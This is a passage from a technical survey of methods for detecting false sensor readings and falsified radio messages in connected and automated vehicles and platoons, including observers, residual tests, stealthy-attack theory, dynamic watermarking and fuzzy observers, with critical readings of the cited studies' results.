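Yang and Lv (2021), in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, apply the idea to measurements of the distance to the car ahead. They assume attackers target the distance sensors, which are accessible from outside the car, rather than the wheel-speed sensor or accelerometer, which may require physical access. N sensors measure the same distance, and at most q of them give false readings at any moment, though the attacker may switch targets.

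The true distance can always be recovered, up to noise, only if fewer than half of the sensors are false. If two of four sensors read 30 metres and the other two read 40, the data don't show which pair is right. With five sensors, of which at most two are false, any three that agree must include a correct one, so the reading they share is correct.

For every group of N − q sensors, the algorithm averages the readings and finds the reading furthest from that average. It then selects the group in which this distance is smallest. The average of the selected group is never wrong by more than three times the largest noise error, however large the attack.

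If the largest noise error is ν, the average of a group of honest sensors is within ν of the truth, and no reading is more than 2ν from that average. The selected group is at least as tight, so its readings are also within 2ν of their average. At least one of its sensors is honest, with a reading within ν of the truth, so the group's average is within 3ν of the truth.

In one simulation, a LiDAR, a radar and an ultrasonic sensor had noise limits of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, so the guarantee allows an error of up to 1.5 metres, which is a lot for cars that follow one another closely. The attack added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 metres to the ultrasonic sensor. Yang and Lv report 100% detection, but the algorithm correctly isolated the ultrasonic sensor in only 13 of 20 tests.

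Scoring explains part of the difference, because detection succeeds if any reading in a window crosses its limit, whereas isolation has to succeed on a single reading. But isolation allowed a disagreement of only 0.6 or 0.9 metres, and errors this large should fall within that range only about 6% of the time. Isolation failed seven times in 20, far more often than the stated set-up predicts, and the study does not explain why.

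The half rule applies to faults as well as attacks, so fog that disturbs two of three distance sensors at once would violate it.

### Ignoring a disturbance on purpose

A hill slows a car down, so the measured speed departs from the speed that the throttle setting would predict, although no sensor is wrong. An unknown input observer has a residual that does not respond to disturbances of this kind. The designer adds them to the model as an unknown signal d:

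xₖ₊₁ = F xₖ + B uₖ + E dₖ

The matrix E specifies which parts of the state the disturbance affects directly. A hill changes the car's acceleration, but the car's position still advances at its current speed. The observer can therefore take the speed from the sensor instead of predicting it from the throttle, and check whether the measured position advances to match. If the speed sensor reads 2 metres per second too high, the expected position moves ahead of the measured position by 2 more metres every second, whatever the slope.

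The same model can also estimate the disturbance. Leaving sensor noise aside, the next measurement contains the effect of d, so the designer can solve for it:

dₖ = (HE)⁺ [yₖ₊₁ − H(F xₖ + B uₖ)]

The brackets contain the part of the new measurement that the known inputs do not explain. The superscript ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which is the matrix counterpart of division. In practice, the estimate x̂ₖ replaces the true state. The calculation works only if each unknown input has a distinct effect on the measurements, so there must be at least as many measurements as unknown inputs. The estimate also needs smoothing to reduce the effect of noise. With readings every 0.1 seconds, an error of 0.4 metres per second in one speed reading looks like an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared.

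However, the observer also ignores any attack that acts in the same way as the disturbance. A false brake command, for example, slows the car just as a hill does. Designers can again use a bank of observers, each ignoring a different input. *An Unknown Input Multi-Observer Approach for Estimation and Control under Adversarial Attacks* (2019) does this for attacks on sensors and actuators together. Its method then switches off the actuators identified as attacked and controls the machine with the rest. *An Unknown Input Multi-Observer Approach for Estimation, Attack Isolation, and Control* (2018) reconstructs the false command to each actuator, and a nonzero value shows that the actuator is under attack. Both papers deal with linear systems in general, not cars specifically. For nonlinear vehicles, designers can blend several linear observers with fuzzy weights.

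In a platoon, a single car may have too few sensors to meet the condition on unknown inputs. In *Distributed Unknown Input Observer Design with Relaxed Conditions* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), each car estimates only the parts of the state that its own unknown inputs do not affect. The cars then exchange these partial estimates over the network to estimate the full state. This loosens the condition on each car but makes its estimate depend on messages from the others.

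### Reading the false signal from the correction

A sliding mode observer corrects its estimate with a push of fixed strength, whatever the size of the residual. If the estimate is above the measurement, the push is downward, and if it is below, the push is upward:

ν = −ρ sgn(x̂ − y)

Here ν is the push, ρ is its strength, and sgn is the sign of the difference, +1 or −1. If ρ is large enough to overcome every disturbance and false signal, the estimate quickly reaches the measurement and then oscillates rapidly close to it.

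The residual is now almost zero, but the average push shows how strongly the false signal affects the estimate. Suppose the false signal drags the estimate down by 2 units per second and ρ is 10. To hold the estimate in place, the observer must push up 60% of the time and down 40%, which averages +2. A smoothing filter extracts this average, called the equivalent output injection, and the detector raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

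A Kalman filter's residual shrinks as its estimate follows a false sensor reading. A sliding mode observer follows the measurement even more closely, but the correction it needs to do so is evidence of the false signal. This works only if the false signal conflicts with the rest of the model. If a constant sensor offset is consistent with the model and the other measurements, the observer needs no lasting correction.

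### Checking a radio message against the radar

Platoons suit this method because a following car can learn about the car ahead in two ways. Keijzer and Ferrari (2019), in *A Sliding Mode Observer Approach for Attack Detection and Estimation*, model car number i as

ṗᵢ = vᵢ
v̇ᵢ = aᵢ
ȧᵢ = (uᵢ − aᵢ) / τ

where p, v and a are its position, speed and acceleration, u is the acceleration it intends, and τ is the lag of its engine, 0.1 seconds in their test. The car measures its own motion, and its front radar measures the gap to the car ahead and their relative speed. By radio it receives uᵢ₋₁, the acceleration that the car ahead intends. This lets the follower react before the gap has changed, so the cars can drive closer together. The target gap is 1.5 metres plus the distance covered in 0.7 seconds, or 7.45 metres at 8.5 metres per second.

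Suppose a false message reports that the car ahead is accelerating at 1 metre per second squared when its speed is constant. If the message were true, the car's speed would rise by about 1.9 metres per second in two seconds. The follower's radar shows no rise after correcting for the follower's own acceleration. In this model, without noise, the filtered correction settles at exactly the error in the reported acceleration, so the follower can detect the error and determine its size.

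Keijzer and Ferrari simulated three cars and attacked one message stream. The alarm came after 0.23 seconds with continuous communication, and after 0.6 seconds with a more realistic protocol in which a car transmits when its motion has changed enough and at least once a second. Neither case produced false alarms. The threshold settled at about 0.35, so in this scenario the detector would miss smaller falsifications.

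Messages that arrive intermittently can also look false when they are out of date. In the simulation, the car ahead began to accelerate at 2.01 seconds, but its next message arrived at 2.4 seconds. Between those times, the observer began to estimate an attack that did not exist. Keijzer and Ferrari therefore widen the threshold to allow for the change between one message and the next. They can calculate this change only after the new message arrives.

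They also prove that their threshold never causes a false alarm if the noise stays within known limits. But they simulated Gaussian noise and set the limits at two standard deviations, so the noise sometimes exceeds them. These runs produced no false alarms, but the proof does not guarantee that, and other runs could produce some.

*Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) treats the false data on each radio link as extra unknowns for an observer to estimate. It also allows the car's own response to change, for instance when the car shifts gear. The false signal may grow without limit as long as it does not change too fast, whereas the two-stage Kalman filter of Sun and colleagues assumed a nearly constant offset.

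### When the sensors and the message are false together

Checking a follower's incoming messages against its radar assumes that the radar readings are correct. *Detection of Network and Sensor Cyber-Attacks in Platoons of Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles* (Keijzer and Ferrari, 2021) drops that assumption and lets the attacker alter everything the follower receives, which includes the radio message and four measurements (the gap, the relative speed, and the follower's own speed and acceleration).

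Four measurements can determine at most four unknowns, so the observer cannot estimate five separate falsifications. One signal must therefore be correct, and Keijzer and Ferrari checked every possible arrangement and found that it must be the relative speed. If it is, the observer can estimate attacks on the other four signals to within a limited error, even when they happen together. This condition is demanding because one radar commonly supplies both the gap and the relative speed, and an attacker who controls it may be able to falsify both.

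They then designed attacks to cause a crash without an alarm, in a simulation of two cars travelling at about 30 kilometres per hour:

- With the relative speed honest, they altered the other four signals by constant amounts. The observer estimated these amounts correctly, but they stayed below the alarm thresholds. The cars still collided, at a low relative speed.
- With the relative speed also false, they made all the lies consistent. The false gap grew at exactly the rate that the false relative speed implied, and the false message contained the acceleration that would have produced both. The observer noticed nothing, and the cars collided at high speed.
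- With the relative speed false but the lies inconsistent, they had to keep the falsification small and oscillating to avoid an alarm. It had almost no effect on the cars.

The crash in the first case is the most worrying, because the detector received the right information but did not respond to it. Its thresholds had to allow for noise and for error in the follower's value for the other car's engine lag, which was 10% off in the simulation. A better model would allow tighter thresholds, which would limit the harm. The consistent attack can do unlimited harm, but the attacker needs perfect knowledge of the model and control of the right signals.

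### Finding the vehicle that sends false data

More vehicles provide more measurements to compare. In *Secure Estimation and Attack Isolation for Connected and Automated Driving* (Yang and Lv, 2021), each car uploads its own position and the relative positions of its neighbours to a cloud server. The server has several versions of every car's position and applies the same group-selection algorithm as before. The algorithm works only if there are at least three versions of each position and fewer than half of them are false.

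To find the source of a false signal, the server compares each car's reports with the selected estimates. Without a fault or attack, a report can differ from an estimate by at most four times the noise limit, because the estimate can be off by three times that limit and the report by one. The server labels a car malicious if its report on any vehicle differs by more than this, even if the cause is a broken sensor rather than an attack.

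The simulation had five cars on a four-lane motorway, two of which added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 metres to all their reports. The server isolated each of these two at the first time step it was within range. The test was easy because the noise limit was 0.5 metres along the road and only 5 millimetres across it, so a sideways error of more than 2 centimetres was enough to expose a car. Ordinary satellite positioning is far less accurate than that.

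With five versions of a position, up to two can be false, but three false versions could outvote the honest cars. The attacker may not need a third car to supply the third version, because in a Sybil attack one attacker invents several identities, each with its own vote. Yang and Lv suggest first running a separate check for invented vehicles, so their guarantee depends on how well that check works.

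Without a central server, each car can combine its estimates with those of its neighbours. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* uses this approach to track human-driven cars, even if each connected car can measure only one of them. Information from each connected car must be able to reach every other, directly or through other cars. The method also assumes at least one trustworthy measurement of each tracked car. This is a weaker requirement than an honest majority, but it may not be possible to identify the trustworthy measurement. For example, if two cars report conflicting positions for a third, there is no way to tell which is right without other information.

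### Separating vehicle messages from roadside commands

Platoons may also take commands from roadside infrastructure. *A Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Scheme For CAV Under Changing Driving Environment* (Ghosh, Saha and Roy, 2024) considers a platoon of connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs) that receives a driving mode by radio, with short gaps for motorways and longer ones for city traffic. An attacker can falsify the message from the car ahead or the mode from the roadside. Either attack can produce a wrong gap, so a single residual cannot distinguish between them.

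Their method gives each following car two observers. The first, the detector, predicts what the gap should be if the messages and the mode are correct. An error in one car also disturbs those behind it, so the detector subtracts the error of the car ahead before it locates the fault. After an alarm, the second observer, the isolator, starts making predictions from the message the car received, even if that message is false, and the correct mode. If the false message explains the car's behaviour, the isolator's prediction fits and it raises no alarm. If the mode is wrong, the prediction still fails and the isolator reports a roadside attack.

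Ghosh and Roy (2025), in *Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO*, tested the method in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. A leader and 11 followers drove on a 600-metre ring road, following speed patterns taken from recorded motorway traffic and a standard city driving cycle. The observers received 20 measurements a second. Each attack targeted the eighth vehicle.

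| Attack | Time to detection | Further time to isolation |
|---|---|---|
| False message between vehicles, city | Within 8 s | Isolator correctly stayed quiet |
| False roadside mode, motorway | Within 6 s | Within 14 s |
| Blocked roadside mode change, entering the city | Within 5 s | Within 8 s |

The method correctly separated the two kinds of attack in all three cases, but that is a small sample. It was also slow. In the 2024 study, which used a simpler simulation, nearly the same false-mode attack took up to 2 seconds to detect and 2 more to isolate, compared with 6 and 14 in SUMO. The later SUMO test also used higher thresholds, so its more realistic traffic may not explain the whole difference.

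In the earlier study, which ran the larger statistical test, Ghosh and colleagues simulated 720 runs with attacks of varying strength. They detected 93% of the attacks, in 11 seconds on average, and missed some of the weaker ones. That may be soon enough to tell a traffic operator that someone is tampering with the roadside equipment, but it is too late to prevent many collisions. The motorway mode keeps cars half a second apart, which is about 15 metres at 30 metres per second. A follower that closes that gap at 2 metres per second hits the car ahead in 7.5 seconds.

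Each follower has its own pair of observers, so the method can handle attacks on several cars at once. In one run of the 2024 study, it detected simultaneous attacks on three cars and correctly picked out the only one with a false roadside mode. Its main limit is that it needs sound reference data. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the leader is not under attack, that the position data used to check the platoon remain correct while the radio network is compromised, and that messages arrive without delay. The isolator must also get the correct mode from a source the attacker has not reached. The method treats every alarm as an attack on one of the two radio links. A failing brake or gap sensor could also set off the detector, but the isolator has no category for such faults.

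## What can a residual test fail to see?

A residual test can miss a false signal when the error is too small to distinguish from ordinary noise. A lower threshold or more readings will help in that case. The test can also miss false data that fit the vehicle's model, because they leave no lasting residual for any threshold to detect.

### The price of a lower threshold

In the earlier speed example, the residual had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second. The table shows what a chi-square test on that residual fails to detect. The last column gives the chance of detecting a sudden error of 1 metre per second on the first reading, before the filter's estimate starts to shift with the error.

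| False positive rate | Largest residual that passes (m/s) | Chance of catching a 1 m/s error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.65 | 10% |
| 1% | 1.29 | 28% |
| 5% | 0.98 | 52% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 64% |

Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% lowers the limit by about a quarter. A better sensor or model lowers the limit without adding false alarms. Halving the residual's standard deviation halves every limit in the middle column.

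For safety, how far the estimated state can differ from the true state matters more than the size of any one residual. Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, therefore judge a detector by the range of estimation errors an attacker could cause without an alarm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) shows that this range is limited only if the state of the cyber-physical system (CPS), a machine under computer control, settles by itself. A car's position does not settle, because no force returns the car to where it was. A large position error can therefore build up while every residual passes the test, unless the car has a trustworthy position measurement.

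### Detectors with memory

A lasting error that is too small to detect in one reading may show up over many. Suppose a detector adds up the chi-square scores of the last ten readings. If the readings are independent, the sum averages 10 and exceeds 23.2 only 1% of the time. A false signal that shifts the residual by 0.57 metres per second raises the average sum to that threshold. This is less than half the 1.29 metres per second required when testing a single reading. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) covers how to set thresholds for this kind of detector.

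CUSUM, which adds up residuals without a fixed window, also does better in theory than the single-reading chi-square test. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, the upper limit on undetected estimation error is at least twice as high for the chi-square test as for CUSUM at false positive rates between 1% and 10%. These are worst-case limits, so the difference in practice may be smaller.

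A test with memory takes longer to raise an alarm, because the evidence has to build up, and its threshold is harder to calculate. The usual formulas assume that successive residuals are independent, but a filter carries part of its error from one step to the next. Porter and colleagues instead found their thresholds from simulations and trial runs. Their test robot, a Segway platform, had five measurements, which gives a theoretical chi-square threshold of 15.1 for a 1% false-alarm rate. The trial runs gave 21.4, probably because real residuals contain more large values than a Gaussian distribution does. The theoretical threshold would have caused too many false alarms, but the higher one also lets larger errors in falsified data go undetected.

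The robot drove down a 16-metre corridor while the researchers added random noise to its readings. With a 5% false positive rate, CUSUM raised an alarm at 98–99% of time steps and the chi-square test at 69%. At 1%, the figures were 51–58% and 47%. A moving average of the residuals raised an alarm at only 32–39% of time steps, which makes sense because random errors of opposite sign cancel in an average.

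In a second test, the researchers replaced the readings with false ones that produced residuals with the same distribution as in normal driving. None of the three detectors raised alarms more often than usual. Adding up residuals over time did not help because they showed no excess over normal residuals.

### False signals that fit the model

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out when a false signal is undetectable in a linear system. Let y(x, a, t) be the measurements at time t if the system starts in state x and receives the false signal a. The signal is undetectable if, for some pair of starting states,

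y(x₁, a, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

The left side describes a system under attack, and the right side describes a healthy system that started in a different state. Both produce the same measurements, so a detector that uses only the measurements and the model cannot distinguish between them.

Suppose a car's only relevant sensor measures speed, and the model assumes the speed is constant. A car travelling at 20.0 metres per second with a sensor offset of 0.8 gives the same readings as a healthy car travelling at 20.8. This is why the residuals in the earlier example shrank towards zero as the filter settled on 20.8.

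Measuring the car's position removes this blind spot, because the position advances more slowly than the speed readings imply. This works only if the position measurement is genuine, since a false position that advanced at 20.8 metres per second would match the speed readings.

The same theory explains why false sensors in an identical set can always be isolated only if they make up fewer than half of it. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that some attack on k signals is impossible to isolate if and only if some attack on at most 2k signals is undetectable. If N sensors measure the same distance, an error is undetectable only when all N share it, so isolation can fail once k reaches half of N. Any blind spot in the noise-free model also exists when the sensors are noisy.

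A false command can also cause motion that the available sensors do not show, so a residual test can miss it. Engineers call this hidden motion the zero dynamics because it contributes zero to the measurements. It is most dangerous if it grows, but *Zero-dynamics Attack, Variations, and Countermeasures* (2021) warns that a system may still be insecure even if its hidden motion does not grow.

### When a car's sideways motion is hidden

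Eslami, Yu and Pirani (2026), in *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics*, applied this theory to a car's sideways motion. They used a bicycle model with two states, sideways speed and yaw rate, and considered false commands that turn the car about its vertical axis. Cars normally have no sensor for sideways speed, so whether a detector can track it depends on the car's other measurements.

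| Measurement the detector uses | Hidden motion |
|---|---|
| Yaw rate | Possible, but fades |
| Sideways acceleration | Possible, and grows under some tyre conditions |
| Forward acceleration | Possible, but fades |
| Yaw rate and sideways acceleration | None |

The results for yaw rate and sideways acceleration come from Shaaban, Fourati and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles*. Eslami and colleagues added forward acceleration, other kinds of attack, and the effects of actuator and tyre limits.

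With yaw rate alone, the hidden sideways speed fades quickly. For the hatchback they simulated at 60 kilometres per hour, the model implies that less than 2% of it remains after a second. With sideways acceleration alone, the hidden motion grows if

a C_f > b C_r

where a and b are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles, and C_f and C_r are the cornering stiffnesses of the front and rear tyres (how much sideways force they produce for a given slip angle). For the hatchback, the left side is 59.3 and the right side 76.6, so the hidden motion fades. It would start to grow if the rear stiffness fell by about 23% while the front stayed the same.

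Worn rear tyres or reduced grip at the rear could cause such a drop, so a car that passes this check when new may fail it later. The car's ordinary motion can still be stable then, so stable handling does not prove that the blind spot is harmless.

Using both measurements works because sideways acceleration in the model depends on yaw rate and sideways speed, so the detector can calculate sideways speed from the measured acceleration and yaw rate. A three-axis inertial unit measures both, so many cars may need only a software change.

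The simulations used detailed car-simulation software but modelled only one vehicle. That vehicle's hidden motion fades whichever sensor is used, so the simulations did not test the more dangerous case, in which the hidden motion grows. The linear model also becomes unreliable near the limit of tyre grip, when detection matters most. Actuator limits help the defender somewhat, because a false command that exceeds them no longer has its intended effect and becomes visible in the measurements.

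Measuring both quantities does not protect the car if an attacker can falsify the commands and the readings together. Eslami and colleagues conclude that such an attacker would have essentially full control of the car's sideways motion. In their simulation, the falsified readings differed slightly from normal ones because the simulated car was not perfectly linear. A detector could in principle use that difference, but its thresholds must already allow for similar model errors.

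### Independent sensors

An extra measurement needs to be out of reach of an attacker who controls the others. For example, a car can check its inertial unit against its wheel speeds. If the wheels are 1.5 metres apart and the car turns at 0.2 radians per second, the outer wheel should travel 0.3 metres per second faster than the inner one. But if both sensors report over the same CAN bus, an attacker with access to it may be able to falsify both. The check is much stronger if one signal has its own wiring or authenticated messages.

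Separate sensors and wiring add cost, and every extra test can raise false alarms. Three independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together raise a false alarm on about 3% of normal readings.

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) argues that keeping the vehicle's model secret is a poor substitute. It also points out that standard risk ratings account for an attack's impact and feasibility, but not whether the vehicle's monitors would detect the attack.

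### Test signals in the commands

A car can also test its sensors by making small random changes to its own commands. This is called dynamic watermarking. The controller adds a signal sₖ that only it knows:

uₖ = π(x̂ₖ, rₖ) + sₖ

The filter receives the full command, so its prediction includes the effect of the test signal sₖ. If the readings are genuine, they contain that effect too, and the residual is uncorrelated with sₖ. Replayed readings lack it, so the effect remains in the residual, which becomes correlated with sₖ. The detector multiplies each residual by the test signal from a few steps earlier and checks whether the average product stays near zero. It also checks that the residuals have their usual variance.

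In a simplified version of the speed example, suppose the test signal randomly changes the speed by plus or minus 0.1 metres per second. With a residual standard deviation of 0.5, the detector needs about 225 readings before the missing effect stands out by three standard deviations, which takes more than 22 seconds at ten readings a second. A signal twice as large needs about 56 readings but disturbs the car twice as much.

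In the Segway experiment, the watermark detector had a 1% false positive rate and raised an alarm at 95–100% of time steps when given the false readings that the other detectors missed. But the test signal increased the robot's average position error from 2.6 to 5.1 centimetres, which Porter and colleagues considered harmless for the task. In a car, passengers might notice a disturbance long before it affected lane keeping.

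The early theory assumed a system that does not change over time, which suits a car at constant speed but not one changing lanes or turning. In 2019, researchers extended it to changing speeds and curves. In *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020), Porter, Dey and colleagues adapted the extension to systems in which a command takes several time steps to affect the measurements. They tested it against replay attacks in 200 simulated runs of a car at up to 7 metres per second and in 20 laps by a one-tenth-scale rover. In both tests, the average score rose above a threshold with a 0.2% false positive rate and stayed there while the attack continued.

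The test conditions were favourable. The simulated position readings had a standard deviation of 0.1 millimetres, and the rover got its position from a motion-capture system. The researchers also calibrated the detector on repeated runs of the same route, 200 for the simulated car and 100 for the rover. A road car cannot do this for every trip, so it would have to calculate the expected residuals from its noise levels, which Porter and colleagues say are difficult to estimate. The test signal was not especially small either, as the simulated steering wheel's turning rate varied with a standard deviation of about 7 degrees per second.

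Wind that is missing from the model can also make a residual test fail. In a lane-keeping simulation in *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017; LTI means linear and time-invariant), the test could not show whether the car was under attack until a model of the wind was added. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) also describes how persistent disturbances reduce accuracy, and simulates a car that switches sensors in response to an attack. Platoons pose a related difficulty while the cars are still settling into formation. *A Unified Attack Detection Strategy for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines additive and multiplicative watermarks to address that period, but tests the method only in simulation.

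A test signal also cannot remove the structural blind spots described above. In a linear system, the effects of separate inputs add up, so the test signal changes the measurements in the same way whether or not there is hidden motion. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that adding a test signal does not expose a false signal that was undetectable without it. Watermarking therefore helps detect replayed or invented readings, but a car with a blind spot in its sideways motion still needs the second measurement.

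A field test suggests that the basic signal can be recovered on the road. In *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025), researchers added random changes to the brake commands of a self-driving Lincoln MKZ on a runway at Texas A&M University. A roadside radar measured the speeds of this car and another one, and the system correctly identified which car was sending the matching radio messages. The test did not involve detecting an attack, but a similar check could help expose vehicles that exist only as radio messages, which the cloud-based voting method proposed by Yang and Lv is vulnerable to.

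## What does fuzzy logic add to detection?

A chi-square test has a sharp cutoff. In the speed example, a residual of 1.28 metres per second passes and one of 1.30 fails, although the two are almost equally suspicious. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh invented in 1965, instead uses a membership function to give each value a number between 0 and 1 for how well a description fits it.

An engineer might decide that a speed residual is "large" to a degree of 0 below 0.5 metres per second and to a degree of 1 above 1.5, with the degree rising in a straight line between them. A residual of 1.1 is then "large" to a degree of 0.6. It can also be "small" to a degree of 0.4, because fuzzy categories may overlap. This degree of membership measures how well a word describes a residual of known size. It is not a probability, so a degree of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the sensor is faulty.

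Papers on vehicles use the word "fuzzy" for three quite different techniques. The first, the Takagi-Sugeno observer, uses degrees of membership to blend several linear models of the car. The other two use degrees of membership in if-then rules, which an engineer writes in one technique and a program learns from data in the other. Good results with one technique are weak evidence that the others work.

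### A model that holds across speeds

A car's tyres resist sideways motion more strongly at low speed, because the same sideways speed then makes a larger angle with the direction of travel. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Takagi-Sugeno fuzzy fault estimator design for nonlinear dynamics of autonomous ground vehicles*, use a bicycle model in which the tyres reduce sideways speed at a rate of

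2(C_f + C_r) / (m v)

where C_f and C_r are again the tyres' cornering stiffnesses, m is the car's mass and v its forward speed. For their 1,481-kilogram car, this comes to 155.6/v. A sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second therefore produces a sideways deceleration of 7.8 metres per second squared at 10 metres per second, but only 2.6 at 30. A linear model fixed at 20 metres per second would predict 3.9 at every speed. At 10 metres per second its error would be as large as its prediction, and a residual test could blame a sensor for it.

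A Takagi-Sugeno model uses one linear model for each end of the speed range and blends them. For speeds from 10 to 30 metres per second, the weights are

w_slow = (1/v − 1/30) / (1/10 − 1/30)
w_fast = 1 − w_slow

At 15 metres per second, 1/v is 0.067, halfway between 0.033 and 0.1, so both weights are 0.5. The blend is half of 15.6 plus half of 5.2, or 10.4, which is exactly 155.6/15. If the weights followed v instead of 1/v, the blend would be wrong at every speed except the two endpoints, as the last column shows.

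| Speed (m/s) | Weight of slow model | Weight of fast model | Blended rate (per second) | Rate if the weights followed v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.4 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 7.8 | 10.4 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Although the weights are degrees of membership in "slow" and "fast", the blend equals the nonlinear term exactly inside the speed range.

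The full model also contains v itself and the sideways speed. Each varying quantity has a low and a high value, so each one doubles the number of linear models, and three quantities require eight. Cars rarely measure sideways speed, so the observer would have to estimate it using weights that depend on the sideways speed itself.

Wang, Pan and colleagues reduce the eight models to four by basing the weights only on 1/v and the yaw rate, both of which the car measures. The observer calculates most of the remaining nonlinear terms directly from the same measurements. That leaves one term with the square of the sideways speed. The difference between its true and estimated values is

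v_y² − v̂_y² = (v_y + v̂_y)(v_y − v̂_y)

The second bracket is the estimation error. If the true and estimated sideways speeds both stay within 1.5 metres per second of zero, the first bracket lies between −3 and 3. The designer can therefore treat the unknown term as the estimation error multiplied by a number in that range, and check the design at both ends. The study uses a general form of this step, the differential mean value theorem.

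### Finding the gains

The observer has a separate correction gain Lᵢ for each linear model and blends the gains with the same weights. Without noise, and leaving aside the squared term, the estimation error ε changes as

εₖ₊₁ = Σ wᵢ (Fᵢ − Lᵢ H) εₖ

Gains that work for each model separately can fail when the models are blended. Suppose the error has two parts, a and b. Under one model, they become 0.5a + 2b and 0.5b at the next step. Under the other, they become 0.5a and 2a + 0.5b. The error dies out under either model alone. But under an even blend, the parts become 0.5a + b and a + 0.5b, so an error of 1 in both parts grows by 50% at every step.

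Designers therefore look for a single measure of the error's size, εᵀPε, that falls at every step under all the models. The matrix P is unknown and so are the gains, and the condition multiplies them together, which makes it hard to solve. Replacing the product P Lᵢ with a new unknown Mᵢ gives a linear matrix inequality:

⎡ P     (P Fᵢ − Mᵢ H)ᵀ ⎤
⎣ P Fᵢ − Mᵢ H     P ⎦ > 0

For a matrix, "> 0" means positive definite, the counterpart of a positive number. The unknowns now appear only in sums, so standard software can find them or report that no solution exists. The designer then recovers each gain as Lᵢ = P⁻¹Mᵢ, as *An Adaptive Observer Design for Takagi-Sugeno type Nonlinear System* (2017) does for a related observer. Because the inequality is linear, if it holds for each model, it also holds for every blend of them, and therefore for every speed in the range.

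A working observer may exist even if the software finds no solution, because using the same P for all speeds is a strict requirement. The 2026 study relaxes this requirement by letting P vary with the weights.

The 2017 observer also estimates unknown model parameters while it runs. In a car, tyre stiffness would be a natural candidate. But the method assumes that the parameters barely change and that the machine's operation provides information about every linear model. A car that spends an hour at motorway speed provides little information about the low-speed model.

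### Tests with steering and torque faults

Most fuzzy observers for cars are designed to detect actuator faults, such as steering that turns the wheels further than commanded. The residual should react strongly to a fault and weakly to disturbances such as wind, so the designer adds two limits to the matrix inequalities. One caps the effect of a disturbance on the residual, and the other sets a minimum effect for a fault. Both apply only within the frequency ranges the designer expects, such as slow changes for a failing steering motor. An attacker could choose a signal outside the range expected for faults, where the minimum no longer applies.

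*Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Fault Detector Design with Finite-Frequency Specifications for Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector of this kind for steering faults, tested in simulation. *Vehicle Actuator Fault Detection With Finite-Frequency Specifications via Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Observers* (Pan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to torque faults and tests it both in simulation and in experiments under realistic driving conditions. The experiments make the 2023 detector one of the better-tested designs in this group.

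An observer can also estimate what the actuators are doing. *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Unknown Input Observers to Estimate Nonlinear Dynamics* treats the steering input and engine torque as unknown inputs and estimates them along with the sideways speed. A monitor could compare the estimated steering angle with the command and treat a lasting difference as a fault. The test connected real-time hardware to a simulated vehicle, so it also checked that the calculation was fast enough.

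The 2026 study by Wang, Pan and colleagues estimates the faults themselves. It assumes that a fault follows a smooth curve over a few readings:

fₖ₊₃ = 3fₖ₊₂ − 3fₖ₊₁ + fₖ

Any constant, straight line or parabola satisfies this equation, so the assumption is looser than that of the two-stage Kalman filter of Sun and colleagues, which treats the offset as nearly constant. In two 20-second simulations, both actuators were faulty at once. The first combined a sudden torque error of 0.3 newton metres with a steering error that oscillated slowly with an amplitude of 0.1 radians, while a side wind blew for one second. In the second, the faults grew during the run and the car changed lanes. The plotted estimates follow the injected faults, but the study reports no error figures, false alarm rate or comparison with another method.

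The sizes of the faults make the result hard to interpret. A steering error of 0.1 radians is enough on its own to send this car round a circle with a radius of about 26 metres, so it should be easy to notice. If the printed units are right, the torque error would change the car's speed by little more than 1 centimetre per second over the whole run, far less than the noise of an ordinary speed sensor. The equations include wind but no sensor noise, so an estimate this fine may not be possible on a real car. Wang, Pan and colleagues call their faults worst-case because they are the largest the design allows, 10% of the normal input, but small faults are usually harder to detect.

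Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzy-Observer-Based Fault-Tolerant Steering Control for Autonomous Driving With Persistent Disturbances*, connect the observer to a controller. The observer estimates the steering fault as the car's speed varies, and the controller uses the estimate to keep steering. Disturbances never stop, so the estimation error does not fall to zero, but the design ensures that it settles within a limited set of values. The controller accounts for the worst case. They tested the system in simulation.

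These designs deal with faults, but the same mathematics can also be used against attacks. The 2026 study cites earlier work by the same group on a fuzzy observer that estimates attacks on sensors and actuators. *Fuzzy-model-based lateral control for networked autonomous vehicle systems under hybrid cyber-attacks* (Lian, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses a fuzzy model to withstand attacks rather than detect them, keeping a car on its path while an attack disturbs the network.

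### Rules that an engineer writes

Fuzzy rules take over after another method has calculated the residuals. A rule for the speed sensor might be:

IF the residual is large AND it is persistent, THEN raise the alarm.

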